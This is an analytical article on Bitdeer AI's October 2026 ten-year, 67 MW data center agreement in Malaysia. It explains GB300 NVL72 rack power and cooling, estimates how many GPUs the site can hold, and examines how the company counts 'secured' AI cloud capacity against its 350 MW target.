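# Bitdeer's third Malaysian AI data center campus: the 67 MW agreement of October 2026

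## What Bitdeer agreed to in October 2026

In early October 2026, Bitdeer AI signed a 10-year agreement for a 67-megawatt (MW) data center in Malaysia called A901. Bitdeer AI is the cloud computing arm of Bitdeer Technologies Group, a Bitcoin mining company based in Singapore. The site is designed for the GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia system that links 72 AI chips (GPUs) in one liquid-cooled rack. Bitdeer AI expects to receive the space in stages, starting in the first quarter of 2027 and finishing in the second. The company says A901 raised its "secured" AI cloud capacity to 273.5 MW across Malaysia, Norway and the United States.

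The contract is a data center services agreement, under which one company provides space, power and cooling in a building and another pays to run its own computers there. Bitdeer AI therefore committed to A901 for ten years without buying it. Providers usually charge for the capacity a tenant has reserved, even when the tenant's computers stand idle, so the length of the term matters. Bitdeer's own customers have so far committed for less time. The customer contract that Bitdeer (2026) announced in August for A102, another Malaysian facility, runs for five years.

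Less than nine months separate the signing from the end of the last delivery quarter. That is too little time to put up a building of this size from bare ground, so construction was presumably well under way by October. The space will also be delivered before any computers are running in it. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer's AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026) reports that the company expects the building at A201, its facility in the southern city of Johor Bahru, to be ready for service in January 2027 and all the equipment to be working in April. If A901 has the same three-month gap, its last computers would go into service in the third quarter of 2027.

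### What the known terms leave out

The publicly known terms do not include the exact location, the owner of the building, the rent or the customers.

A data center depends on its local grid connection and, in many designs, on local water, so the location matters. The owner matters because Bitdeer AI can't install anything until that company has finished the building and brought in the power. Outsiders who knew the owner's name could check what else it has built and whether it finished on time. Without knowing the rent, they can't work out how much A901 has to earn to cover its costs.

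EconoTimes's coverage of the company's operating update of 19 October reported customer commitments for A201 but did not mention A901. Bitdeer may have signed for the building before finding a customer, or it may have a customer it has not announced. Its August release describes its policy in two ways. The main text says Bitdeer develops data center capacity "consistent with contracted demand," while the legal notice at the end says it develops capacity "ahead of demand" and commits money for GPUs only against signed contracts. The second version would allow Bitdeer to sign an agreement like A901's before it had customers. Until customers signed, the building would be Bitdeer's main exposure, since it would not yet have bought the GPUs.

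### The third campus, but not the third facility

A901 is Bitdeer's third data center campus in Malaysia. The first is in Cyberjaya, a planned technology town south of Kuala Lumpur, and the second is in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. Both earlier campuses hold more than one block of capacity, so the number of campuses is lower than the number of buildings or contracts.

In August, The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Secures $400M Malaysia AI Contract, Targets 350 MW by 2028* listed 2 MW in operation and 9.5 MW under development in Cyberjaya, and a 10-year lease for 21.7 MW in Johor Bahru. A month later, Bitdeer added 65.1 MW on the Johor campus, according to The Datatech Times' *Bitdeer AI adds 65MW Johor facility as AI cloud pipeline tops $7bn* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement.

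| Campus | Facility | Capacity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberjaya | First block | 2 MW | Operating by August 2026 |
| Cyberjaya | A102 | 9.5 MW | Customer services due to start in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Johor | A201 | 21.7 MW | Building due to be ready in January 2027 |
| Johor | Second facility | 65.1 MW | Announced in September 2026 |
| Third campus | A901 | 67 MW | Space due in the first and second quarters of 2027 |

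On this count, A901 is the fifth block of capacity and the largest by a small margin. Bitdeer has experience operating AI computers in Malaysia, but A901 is more than thirty times the size of what it had running there in August.

The facility numbers A102 in Cyberjaya and A201 in Johor suggest that the first digit stands for the campus, but the third campus's number starts with 9. In October 2025, Bitdeer (2025) opened what it called its first facility in Malaysia in Penang, in the northwest. That site is a hub for supply chain management and for hardware and software design, so it does not count among the data center campuses.

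### What Bitdeer rents, and what it sells

Two kinds of rental meet at A901, and company announcements in this industry often run them together.

An AI cloud provider rents out computers that customers use over a network. It buys the AI chips, installs them and keeps them running. Because it owns the chips, it bears the risk that they will lose value, as a car rental company does with its cars.

In colocation, a landlord rents space, power and cooling to a tenant that brings its own computers. The landlord maintains the building and keeps the power on, but has no stake in the computers.

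At A901, Bitdeer AI is the tenant in something close to a colocation deal with the building's owner, and it plans to use the space to sell AI cloud services to its own customers. It may also offer hosting there, since Bitdeer describes A102, which has the same GB300 design, as capable of both GPU cloud services and "data hosting" from a single site. Hosting brings in less money per megawatt because the customer supplies the chips, but it ties up far less of Bitdeer's capital. The split between cloud services and hosting at A901 is unknown.

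A data center's size is normally given in megawatts of power, because power limits how many chips the building can run. Gross megawatts cover everything the site draws, including cooling equipment and electrical losses, while IT megawatts cover only the power available to the computers.

A901's 67 MW is almost certainly its IT capacity. Bitdeer had secured about 332 "IT MW" of AI cloud capacity by the time of its November results, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026), and that total includes A901. The site will therefore need more than 67 MW from the grid. If cooling and losses added 25 percent, which is plausible in a hot climate but is not a figure Bitdeer has given, the site would draw about 84 MW at full load.

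### Who deals with whom

At least four parties have to perform before anyone can use a chip at A901.

The building's owner provides the hall, the electrical equipment and the cooling, and normally arranges the grid connection too. Bitdeer AI pays the owner under the services agreement.

Bitdeer obtains the chips separately. Nvidia designs the GB300 NVL72, and server manufacturers usually assemble and sell the finished racks. In its October update, Bitdeer reported that it had procured more than 100 GPU racks "at market prices," as EconoTimes noted, but did not link them to A901. Bitdeer AI is a "preferred NVIDIA Cloud Partner," a tier in Nvidia's program for cloud companies that run on its hardware. The status is useful in marketing and probably in getting technical help. It does not make Nvidia a party to the A901 agreement, and the known terms do not reserve any chips for the site.

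The customer signs with Bitdeer AI, pays for computing over a fixed period, and does not have to deal with the building's owner.

Bitdeer AI is the only party that has a contract with each of the others. If the building is late, the racks go into storage and the customer waits for its service. If the racks are late, Bitdeer AI may owe rent on an empty hall. The risks Bitdeer listed for investors in August cover the same dependencies: equipment delivery schedules, site readiness and power availability, financing, and customer performance.

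### How a Bitcoin miner came to rent AI data centers

Bitdeer's founder is Jihan Wu, who earlier co-founded Bitmain, the largest maker of Bitcoin mining machines. Bitdeer started as a business inside Bitmain and became a separate company under Wu in 2021. The Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *6 A. Bitdeer Industrial Inc. Board Packet* (2025), a state file on a plant where Bitdeer planned to assemble mining machines, dates the company's founding to 2020. Bitdeer's shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange.

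Bitcoin miners use specialized computers to try enormous numbers of answers to a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds a valid answer adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects new bitcoin. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners looked for large, cheap supplies of it. In a January 2026 release carried by CIO Influence, Bitdeer claimed about 3 gigawatts (3,000 MW) of power capacity across the United States, Norway, Bhutan and Canada.

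Mining still brings in most of Bitdeer's revenue. Of the $320.7 million that the company reported for the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes attributed $217.5 million to mining on its own account and $59.9 million to co-mining. AI cloud brought in $20.4 million, about 6 percent of the total, up from $1.8 million a year earlier. Mining is not very profitable at the moment. Bitdeer produced more than three times as much bitcoin as in the same quarter of 2025, but its gross profit fell from $39.7 million to $10.8 million as electricity and depreciation costs rose. Its net loss was $125.5 million.

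A rough comparison suggests that AI cloud could bring in about fifteen times as much revenue per megawatt as mining. At the end of September, Bitdeer's own mining sites were making 82.3 billion billion guesses a second. Recent mining machines use roughly 15 to 20 joules per trillion guesses, which implies a draw of 1.2 to 1.6 gigawatts. Based on the quarter's revenue from the company's own mining, that is between $0.5 million and $0.7 million per megawatt per year. For AI cloud, The Block's *Bitdeer stock tumbles 30% after Q3 report but analysts defend long-term outlook* cited an analyst's figure in late 2025 of more than $2 billion a year from 200 MW, or about $10 million per megawatt. The true ratio could be well below fifteen, because the mining number is an estimate and the AI number assumes that customers use every chip. Much of the extra revenue also goes on GPUs, which cost far more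 per megawatt than mining machines. Even so, a company that already has a large grid connection, which is the scarce input, has an obvious reason to try AI.

Other miners have reached the same conclusion. EconoTimes reported that Core Scientific, a US miner that now leases data center space to an AI cloud company, plans to stop its own mining by the end of 2026.

Mining chips can only mine, so converting a mining site to AI means replacing them. The buildings often have to be replaced too, since many are little more than sheds with fans, and racks like the GB300 need liquid cooling and a much more dependable power supply. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of AI cloud providers, notes that a report on the suitability of Bitdeer's site in Massillon, Ohio, praised its land, power, fiber and water but didn't mention the existing buildings. It infers that Bitdeer, like other miners, planned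 to demolish them, build on the powered land, and lease out the result as a bare building or as colocation, for 10 to 15 percent over its costs.

Bitdeer developed its AI cloud alongside these plans, starting with an Nvidia DGX SuperPOD, a cluster that Nvidia sells as a package. In January 2026 it announced a deployment in Malaysia of the GB200 NVL72, the predecessor of the system intended for A901. There is little independent evidence of how well it runs. SemiAnalysis tried two GB200 machines at Bitdeer's Malaysian site in April 2026, but it ran short of time and could not configure the software needed to confirm that the fast links between the chips were working, so the test was inconclusive rather than a failure.

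In the January release, Bitdeer presented its own land as its main route into AI. CIO Influence reported that the company was converting two former mining sites, in Washington State (13 MW) and Tennessee (37 MW), and building data centers in Clarington, Ohio (570 MW) and Tydal, Norway (175 MW). Progress has been slower than planned. In late 2025, Bitdeer aimed to devote 200 MW to AI computing by late 2026, according to The Block. Annualized AI cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $82 million, or 4 percent of what the analyst thought 200 MW could earn. By August, the company's new target was up to 350 MW by the first quarter of 2028.

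Bitdeer has 3 gigawatts of its own but is renting 67 MW from another company, most likely to get capacity sooner. A901 is larger than the Washington and Tennessee conversions combined, and Bitdeer AI will have all of it by mid-2027 if the owner keeps to the schedule. Bitdeer also cites location. It wants sites in markets with plentiful power, close to fast-growing business demand for AI, and none of the four countries in its January list is in Southeast Asia. By renting in Malaysia, Bitdeer gives up its original advantage of cheap power on land it controls and has to compete there as a tenant like any other AI cloud company.

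## How much computing 67 megawatts can hold

If Bitdeer fills A901 as densely as it plans to fill A201 in Johor, the building will hold about 395 GB300 NVL72 systems, or roughly 28,400 GPUs. This is an estimate because Bitdeer has not published a count for the site. Dividing the 67 MW by the power rating of the racks alone gives about 35,700 GPUs but leaves no power for the network and storage they need.

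### What is in a GB300 NVL72

The GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet a little over two meters tall in which 72 GPUs work as one computer. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*, a guide from one of the companies that sell the system, lists 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two general-purpose processors (CPUs). The GPUs do most of the arithmetic, and the 36 CPUs feed them data and run the operating software. Nine more trays contain the switches that connect the GPUs.

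Those connections, which Nvidia calls NVLink, are the main reason to buy the rack. A large AI model does not fit on one GPU. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least four GPUs just to hold the parameters. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results and sit idle until they arrive. Within the rack, each GPU can send and receive a total of 1.8 terabytes a second, and Nvidia puts the total for all 72 at 130 terabytes a second. The ordinary network between racks runs at 800 gigabits a second per GPU, about a ninth as fast in each direction. The rack has 20 terabytes of GPU memory and another 17 terabytes of slower memory attached to the CPUs.

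Nvidia packs the GPUs so tightly because NVLink runs over copper wires at the back of the cabinet, and copper carries signals this fast for only a meter or two. This does not save electricity. The GB300 rack needs about 1.9 kilowatts (kW) per GPU, slightly more than the DGX B300, Nvidia's air-cooled server with the same generation of chip. Each DGX B300 holds eight GPUs, and Nvidia's reference design, *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, puts four servers in a rack at about 56 kW, or 1.75 kW per GPU.

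Lenovo Press lists the rack's thermal design power, the figure engineers use to plan wiring and cooling, as 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. Together, about 110 American homes use 135 kW on average.

### Power in, heat out

In a typical data center, transformers step down the high-voltage power from the grid, and switchgear divides it among the halls. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until backup generators start. Some of the power goes to pumps, fans and chillers, and the rest, which at A901 should be the 67 MW, goes to the computers.

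Each GB300 rack converts alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, using six or eight 33 kW "power shelves". Buyers who want spare capacity in case a shelf fails choose eight. A rack drawing 135 kW at 50 volts needs 2,700 amps, so a solid metal bar at the back of the rack distributes the power. The trays then lower the voltage to roughly one volt at the chips.

The load also fluctuates when thousands of GPUs train one model, because they calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. The GB300's power shelves store a little energy to smooth out these swings. When Nvidia trained a language model with the new shelves, it measured a 30 percent reduction in peak demand on the grid.

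Almost all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat. In the GB300, metal plates with coolant running through them sit directly on the GPUs, CPUs and switch chips. Hoses carry the warmed coolant to a coolant distribution unit, a heat exchanger that passes the heat to the building's separate water loop. That loop carries the heat to outdoor equipment, which releases it into the air.

Air alone could hardly cool these racks. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (Yang, 2025), a set of slides by an Nvidia systems architect, puts the coolant requirement for a group of eight GB300 racks at about 1,000 liters a minute. That flow implies that the coolant warms by about 14°C. To remove one rack's full 135 kW with air that warmed by 17°C, fans would have to push about seven cubic meters of air through the cabinet every second.

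A GB300 hall still needs an air cooling system as well as a liquid one, because the drives, network plugs and some power parts in each rack have no cold plates. Lenovo Press' interactive model of the rack, *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, splits the heat into 118 kW for the liquid and 18 kW for the air.

The amount of electricity those systems use depends on the climate. Liquid-cooled chips tolerate warm coolant, which Yang assumes to be 40°C. Where the outside air is much cooler than that, fans can release the heat without chillers, which use far more power. In planning guidance for sites that run coolant at 45°C, Nvidia expects a cool place like Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, and Arizona to need some for much of the year. Malaysian afternoons usually reach the low 30s Celsius all year, so the gap between the air and coolant temperatures is small but fairly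 steady. A901 may therefore be able to cool its liquid loop with little help from chillers. The air in the halls has to be cooler than the coolant, so cooling it probably requires chillers every day.

### Why an ordinary cloud hall won't do

Most cloud data centers use far less power per rack. The exam study notes *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements* give 3 to 10 kW for a traditional enterprise rack. A GB300 rack needs as much power as fourteen 10 kW racks, and the 18 kW of heat it gives off to the air alone is nearly twice what one 10 kW rack produces.

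A cloud hall with 67 MW of capacity would therefore have enough power in total, but its cables and breakers would spread that power across 6,700 or more positions at up to 10 kW each. To install GB300 racks, the owner would have to run much heavier electrical supplies to a few hundred positions and leave most of the floor empty. The owner would also have to bring water pipes into the room, add coolant distribution units, and find space outdoors for new heat-rejection equipment. Some raised floors cannot take the weight of these racks. By Lenovo Press's figures, the 27 compute and switch trays in each rack weigh 675 kg without the power shelves, cables, coolant and cabinet.

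Supermicro (2025), a server manufacturer, offers a 200 kW unit that avoids some of the plumbing. It stands beside the rack and transfers heat from the coolant to the air in the room. This suits a company that wants one or two racks in an existing building, but not one that wants hundreds, because the hall's air conditioning still has to remove all the heat.

A 67 MW building is therefore useful to Bitdeer only if its owner has designed it for this kind of rack, so Bitdeer could not easily move its racks to another landlord's hall if A901 were late.

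### From megawatts to GPUs

The best guide to A901 is Bitdeer's own plan for A201. In its second-quarter results, Bitdeer (2026) listed that site at 21.7 IT MW and said it would support 128 GB300 NVL72 systems. Applying the same ratio to A901 takes three steps:

- 21.7 MW ÷ 128 systems = 169.5 kW per system
- 67 MW ÷ 169.5 kW = 395 systems
- 395 systems × 72 GPUs = 28,440 GPUs

The upper bound instead uses the rack's rated power of 135 kW. At that power, 67 MW could run 496 racks, or about 35,700 GPUs. The two methods differ by 34.5 kW per system, and Yang's slides explain nearly all of that difference.

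They give power requirements for a block of exactly 128 GB300 racks. These racks need 17.6 MW continuously and 19.2 MW at peak, or 150 kW each at peak, which is 15 kW above the rating. Another 130 racks for storage, network switches and management computers draw 2 MW in total, adding nearly 16 kW per GB300 rack and bringing the block's peak to 21.2 MW. Bitdeer's 21.7 MW leaves half a megawatt over, or about 4 kW per GB300 rack, presumably as a margin. A201 therefore looks like a standard Nvidia layout with enough power for every rack to peak at once.

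| Basis of the estimate | Power per system | Systems in 67 MW | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer's plan for A201 | 169.5 kW | 395 | 28,400 |
| Nvidia layout at peak load | 165.6 kW | 404 | 29,100 |
| Nvidia layout at continuous load | 153.1 kW | 437 | 31,500 |
| Rated power of the GPU racks alone | 135 kW | 496 | 35,700 |

All four rows are estimates. The first is the most likely, because the same company would be installing the same system in another building it rents. The last is an upper limit that no working site would reach at full power, since GPUs are of little use to customers without storage or a network.

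The site could also hold slightly fewer than 395 systems. Bitdeer's second Johor facility, at 65.1 MW, is exactly three times the size of A201, which suggests that the company plans in blocks of 128 systems. A901 has room for three such blocks, with 1.9 MW left over. If Bitdeer installs only those three blocks, the site will hold 384 systems and 27,648 GPUs.

These estimates assume that the 67 MW is IT capacity. If it were gross capacity, and cooling and losses added 25 percent to the computers' own load, only 53.6 MW would reach the computers, enough for about 316 systems and 22,800 GPUs. The two measures are easy to confuse. Bitdeer lists the first two phases of its site in Tydal, Norway, at 66.5 MW each, almost the same as A901, but says the pair will provide 121 IT MW. That is 60.5 MW per phase, enough for about 357 systems.

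### How large that is

Bitdeer had 4,328 GPUs deployed at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes. A901 alone would hold between six and seven times as many. Computing power would increase by even more, because the existing fleet includes older GPUs. In its update for May, Bitdeer (2026) listed five types, going back to the H100 from 2022.

According to the same update, the company had put two GB300 NVL72 systems into production. They were apparently its first, since the type does not appear in the April list. Together they contain 144 GPUs, but the fleet grew by only 64 that month, so Bitdeer probably withdrew some older machines. Going from two of these systems to nearly 400 is a bigger step than the total GPU count suggests. A small team can deal with leaks, failed links and faulty trays by hand on two racks, but in a building of 400 these faults will be happening somewhere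 nearly all the time.

A901 would still be small beside the largest AI sites. The campus in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe has been building for OpenAI's use was planned at about 1,200 MW, roughly fourteen times the 84 MW that A901 might draw from the grid. The AI company xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at its Colossus site in Memphis in 2025, seven times the estimate for A901. But Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s, so A901 would have been big enough to train a leading model then. By 2026 standards it is a mid-sized site, better suited to running models for customers or training smaller ones.

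### Do megawatts measure computing?

The same number of megawatts can support different amounts of computing, depending on the chips. Even consecutive generations of Nvidia chips differ in computing per megawatt, and the size of the difference depends on the type of calculation.

AI chips save time and energy by working with short, imprecise numbers. FP4 uses four bits per number and FP8 uses eight, while scientific simulations often need the 64 bits of FP64. The speeds below are in petaflops, or millions of billions of calculations a second. They are based on Nvidia's published specifications for the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, and on the power needed for eight racks and their supporting equipment. This power is 1.2 MW for the GB200, according to Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, and 1.25 MW for the GB300, according to Yang.

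| Per megawatt | GB200 | GB300 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 4,800 petaflops | 6,900 petaflops | +44% |
| FP8 speed | 4,800 petaflops | 4,600 petaflops | −4% |
| FP64 speed | 19 petaflops | 0.6 petaflops | −97% |
| GPU memory | 89 terabytes | 128 terabytes | +43% |

(The FP8 speeds assume that the chip can skip some zeros in the data, which Nvidia calls sparsity. The FP4 speeds don't.)

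For running a chatbot in FP4, 67 MW of GB300s does nearly 50% more work than 67 MW of the older GB200s. For training a model in FP8, the GB300's specified performance per megawatt is no better, although its extra memory may help. It is far worse for weather simulation in FP64, because Nvidia cut most of the FP64 capability from this generation to make room for AI arithmetic.

The gain over older chips is larger but harder to quantify. Nvidia projects that a GB300 produces five times as much text per megawatt as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, when both run the DeepSeek R1 model on long prompts. The headline figure on the same page, 50, multiplies that fivefold gain by a tenfold gain in speed for each user, so it does not measure work per megawatt. Nvidia's *DGX B300* lists up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper, but for AI agents that need very quick responses.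 Both claims can be true, because an older server can handle only a few users at once when every user needs a fast answer, and its output per megawatt falls sharply.

Both claims come from the company that sells the chips, but the hardware specifications allow a rough check of the lower one. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10.2 kW and does about 16 petaflops in FP8 without sparsity. On the same basis, the GB300 does about 1.7 times as much per kilowatt. It reaches a factor of five only in FP4, which the H100 does not support. So most of the fivefold gain depends on whether the customer's model still works well with four-bit numbers.

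A site with more GPUs can do less computing. Based only on the servers' rated power, 67 MW could run about 52,500 H100s or 35,700 GPUs in GB300 racks, but the H100s would do less work in total.

Bitdeer plans to use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the GB300, at another Malaysian site, A103. Nvidia's planning guidance uses 227 kW per Vera Rubin rack, so 67 MW could power 295 racks, or about 21,200 GPUs. Each rack would have to do at least 1.7 times as much work as a GB300 rack for the site's total output to increase. When Nvidia launched Vera Rubin in January 2026, it advertised 50 petaflops per GPU for running models in FP4, against 15 for the GB300. If real workloads show the same gain, 67 MW would do about twice as much work with Vera Rubin as with the GB300.

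An operator can also fit more GPUs of the same model by managing their power. GPUs rarely all need full power at once, and most run more efficiently somewhat below their maximum. Nvidia sells a design method and control software, called MaxLPS, that caps the power of each GPU and moves unused power to where it is needed. Nvidia claims that a site can fit up to 40 percent more GPUs this way. Applied to the estimate for A901, that would give nearly 40,000 GPUs, more than the "ceiling" of 35,700, which is calculated at full rated power. The claim is a best case, though. Part of the gain comes from using less power to cool the whole site, which would not increase a fixed 67 MW of IT power, and Nvidia expects less headroom for training than for running models. The building would also need spare rack positions, cooling and network capacity from the start.

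Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of chips every year or two, so Bitdeer will probably want to replace the GB300s before its ten-year agreement ends. Whether it can install 227 kW racks, or whatever Nvidia sells by then, depends on how much power and coolant the owner has provided for each rack position, which can't be worked out from the 67 MW total.

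## What "secured capacity" counts

Bitdeer counts AI cloud capacity as secured if it owns the capacity or holds it under a signed data center services agreement. A site can therefore count before it has power, GPUs or a customer. The company's last full site list before the A901 agreement, for the end of July 2026, includes just 2 MW of operating AI cloud capacity.

### Five states of a megawatt

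Negotiating for capacity costs Bitdeer little and may not produce a lease. In autumn 2025, the company was looking for data center space in Southeast Asia and had "potential lease agreements under negotiation," according to TipRanks' *Bitdeer mines 511 bitcoins in October* (2025). None of that space was secured, because either side could still withdraw.

Capacity becomes secured when Bitdeer signs the agreement, which obliges the building's owner to deliver the space and Bitdeer to pay for it. A901 was at this stage in October 2026.

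A site is built when the hall, the cooling and the electrical equipment are in place, and energized when it first receives operating power. Bitdeer's site list has a column for when each site will be "ready for service," which roughly means built and energized. Bitdeer defines it as the completion of usable power, "independent of tenant equipment delivery," so a site can be ready for service with no computers in it.

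Capacity earns revenue only after someone has installed and tested the GPUs and a customer has started paying. EconoTimes reported that at the end of September, utilization of Bitdeer's 4,328 GPUs was 95 percent and its current orders were worth about $86 million a year. Utilization seems to mean the share of GPUs that customers have subscribed to, not how hard the chips are working, since a year earlier TipRanks reported 87 percent utilization when customers had subscribed to 510 of 584 GPUs.

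The 2 MW at Cyberjaya can't power all of those 4,328 GPUs. Even if every one were an H100, the oldest type in the fleet, 2 MW would run only about 1,600. Bitdeer probably pays other companies for the rest, either for space or for ready-to-use computing capacity. Its second-quarter accounts support this. AI cloud cost Bitdeer $16.3 million that quarter, of which only $4.0 million was depreciation and share-based pay, and the company mentions a growing "AI cloud service fee." So the site list omits some of the capacity that earns money today.

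Sites don't always pass through these states in the same order. A rented building in Malaysia usually goes up first and gets power near the end, while a former Bitcoin mine has power from the start but may have no suitable building. At Wenatchee, in Washington State, Bitdeer has removed the mining data center and applied for a permit to build an AI one. Neither of the headings Bitdeer uses for the following sites corresponds to "secured": it still lists Wenatchee's 13 MW under "Online Electrical Capacity," and it lists A201, which has a signed ten-year lease, under "Pipeline Electrical Capacity."

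### The sites in the count

The Malaysian sites are known individually. The capacity in Norway and the United States is what remains after subtracting them from Bitdeer's total.

| Site | MW | How Bitdeer holds it | State | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberjaya, first block | 2 | Lease, length unconfirmed | Operating | Already in service |
| A102, Cyberjaya | 9.5 | Unconfirmed | In progress | Power in first quarter of 2027 |
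| A201, Johor Bahru | 21.7 | 10-year lease | Secured | Handover in first quarter of 2027 |
| Second Johor facility | 65.1 | Agreement, length unconfirmed | Secured | Unconfirmed |
| A901, third campus | 67 | 10-year services agreement | Secured | Handover in first and second quarters of 2027 |
| Malaysia, subtotal | 165.3 | | | |
| Norway and United States | 108.2 | Probably owned | In conversion or construction | Probably second half of 2027 |
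| Total after A901 | 273.5 | | | |
| A103, Malaysia | 60 | 8-year agreement | Secured | Unconfirmed |
| Total after A103 | 333.5 | | | |

It isn't clear whether Bitdeer rents A102. In the July list, Bitdeer attached the footnote "under lease arrangement" to the first Cyberjaya block and to Johor Bahru, but not to the 9.5 MW at Cyberjaya. Bitdeer may own that facility, may not have signed the lease by then, or may have omitted the footnote by mistake.

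A trade press article, w.media's *Bitdeer AI expects US$ 800 million revenue from Johor data center*, also wrongly places A102 in Johor. Bitdeer's list puts A102's 9.5 MW in Cyberjaya and only the 21.7 MW in Johor Bahru. The mistake probably arose because Bitdeer (2026) gave the location only as Malaysia when it announced on 1 September that it had sold all of A102, then named Johor Bahru as the site it would concentrate on next. The correction leaves the total unchanged but lowers the Johor campus's capacity from 96.3 MW to 86.8 MW.

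### What makes up the other 108.2 MW

Bitdeer says its secured capacity is in Malaysia, Norway and the United States. If the Malaysian list is complete, the remaining 108.2 MW must be in Norway and the United States. Subtracting the Malaysian capacity at the time from September's total of 206.5 MW also leaves 108.2 MW, which suggests that the September and October increases came entirely from Malaysia.

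How the 108.2 MW divides between Norway and the United States is unknown, but the July list contains three plausible projects:

- Knoxville, Tennessee: an 86 MW mining site that Bitdeer plans to convert to AI cloud by the third quarter of 2027
- Wenatchee, Washington: the 13 MW conversion, which has no completion date because Bitdeer plans to redesign it for newer Nvidia GPUs
- Tydal, Norway, third phase: two more data halls, 47 MW in all, for colocation or AI cloud in the second half of 2027

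The three sites add up to 146 MW, and no combination of them makes 108.2 MW. A mismatch is expected if Bitdeer lists these sites in gross megawatts and reports secured capacity in IT megawatts. Bitdeer (2026) gave a ratio of 133 gross MW to 121 IT MW for Tydal's first two phases. At that ratio, the third phase would provide about 43 IT MW, leaving about 65 IT MW for the United States.

Knoxville alone could supply the 65 MW at a ratio of 1.3 gross megawatts per IT megawatt, which is plausible. Adding Wenatchee would raise the ratio to 1.5, which is high for new liquid-cooled halls, so Bitdeer is most likely counting Knoxville and the third phase at Tydal. This is still a guess, since Bitdeer may count only part of a site, and the remainder could include a few megawatts of rented space where its existing GPUs run. But Knoxville is very probably included, because Wenatchee and the third phase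 at Tydal total at most 60 MW.

The remainder is too small to include any of the larger American sites in full. Rockdale in Texas has 563 MW online, while in Ohio, Clarington has 570 MW planned and Weathersfield has 300 MW planned.

### Three agreements in about a month

By subtraction, Bitdeer had 141.4 MW of secured capacity at the start of September. It added 192.1 MW over roughly the next month, all in Malaysia.

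| Agreement | MW added | Secured total | Share of 350 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September's agreement | | 141.4 (calculated) | 40% |
| Second Johor facility, mid-September | 65.1 | 206.5 | 59% |
| A901, early October | 67 | 273.5 | 78% |
| A103, within four days of A901 | 60 | 333.5 | 95% |

The September agreement, which The Datatech Times reported on the 15th, makes the whole Johor campus larger than A901. At the density planned for A201, the new building would hold 384 GB300 NVL72 systems, or about 27,600 GPUs.

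A901 followed in early October, and within four days Bitdeer announced A103, a 60 MW site in Malaysia under an eight-year agreement. The two October agreements total 127 MW, nearly four times the 33.2 MW Bitdeer had in the country before September.

A103's number suggests it belongs to the Cyberjaya campus, like A102. If so, that campus would grow from 11.5 MW to 71.5 MW, and all three Malaysian campuses would be similar in size. The numbering is weak evidence, though, since A901 is on the third campus.

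60 MW would be enough for 264 racks (about 19,000 GPUs) of the Vera Rubin type that Bitdeer plans to install at A103. That is a third fewer GPUs than the estimate for A901, but based on Nvidia's advertised speeds for running models in FP4, they would do about twice as much work.

The A103 agreement is also two years shorter. If a customer signed for five years, as at A102, and started when the building opened, Bitdeer would then have three years left on its agreement to fill the space again, compared with five at A901. Multiplying capacity by length gives 480 megawatt-years for A103 and 670 for A901. By that measure, the A103 commitment is 72 percent the size of A901's, although its capacity is 90 percent as large. The rent could change that comparison, but it is unknown for both sites.

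With A103, Malaysia makes up 225.3 MW of the 333.5 MW, or 68 percent.

### The target of up to 350 MW

Bitdeer's target is "up to 350MW" of AI cloud data center capacity by the first quarter of 2028. In October, the secured total reached 95 percent of that target. The remaining 16.5 MW is less than the size of A201.

But the target is for capacity "delivered" to Bitdeer, not capacity it has secured. The 2 MW operating at the end of July was 0.6 percent of 350 MW. The Energy Mag made a similar comparison in August and pointed to the contracting, construction and financing still needed. The three agreements since then cover much of the space Bitdeer needs, but none of that space has been delivered.

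The sites with known dates up to mid-2027 are the first Cyberjaya block, A102, A201 and A901. They total 100.2 MW, or 29 percent of the target. The other 233.3 MW consists of the second Johor facility, A103 and the sites in Norway and the United States. If none of that arrives before July 2027, Bitdeer will need to take delivery of more than twice as much capacity in the last nine months as it did before then.

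"Delivered" could also mean several things. In the main text of its August release, Bitdeer refers to "AI Cloud data center capacity," but the company description at the end calls the same 350 MW "AI-ready." If a finished hall with power and cooling counts as AI-ready even when empty, Bitdeer could meet the target before buying most of the GPUs. The target is also "up to" 350 MW, so a smaller amount would not strictly contradict it.

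### Why the November figure was lower

Bitdeer reported about 332 IT MW in its November results, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) gives the same figure. This is 1.5 MW less than October's total, a difference that rounding alone doesn't explain.

Bitdeer is unlikely to have lost a site that has yet to open, because the smallest, A102, is 9.5 MW, and losing it would have cut the total to 324 MW. More likely, the total leaves out the 2 MW already operating at Cyberjaya, which would make it 331.5 MW, or 332 MW when rounded. Bitdeer may have decided to report only capacity still to come, or it may have given up the lease. Alternatively, it may have remeasured one or more sites, for example by switching from a gross figure to an IT figure. The difference is less than half a percent.

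### Where the definition is hard to apply

A letter of intent does not count, because it records that two parties intend to make a deal but usually doesn't oblige them to make it. Bitdeer let a letter of intent with a development partner expire in September 2025, when it decided to take a larger direct role in AI data centers, according to Bitdeer (2025). If the company had counted any capacity based on that letter, it might have had to subtract that capacity later.

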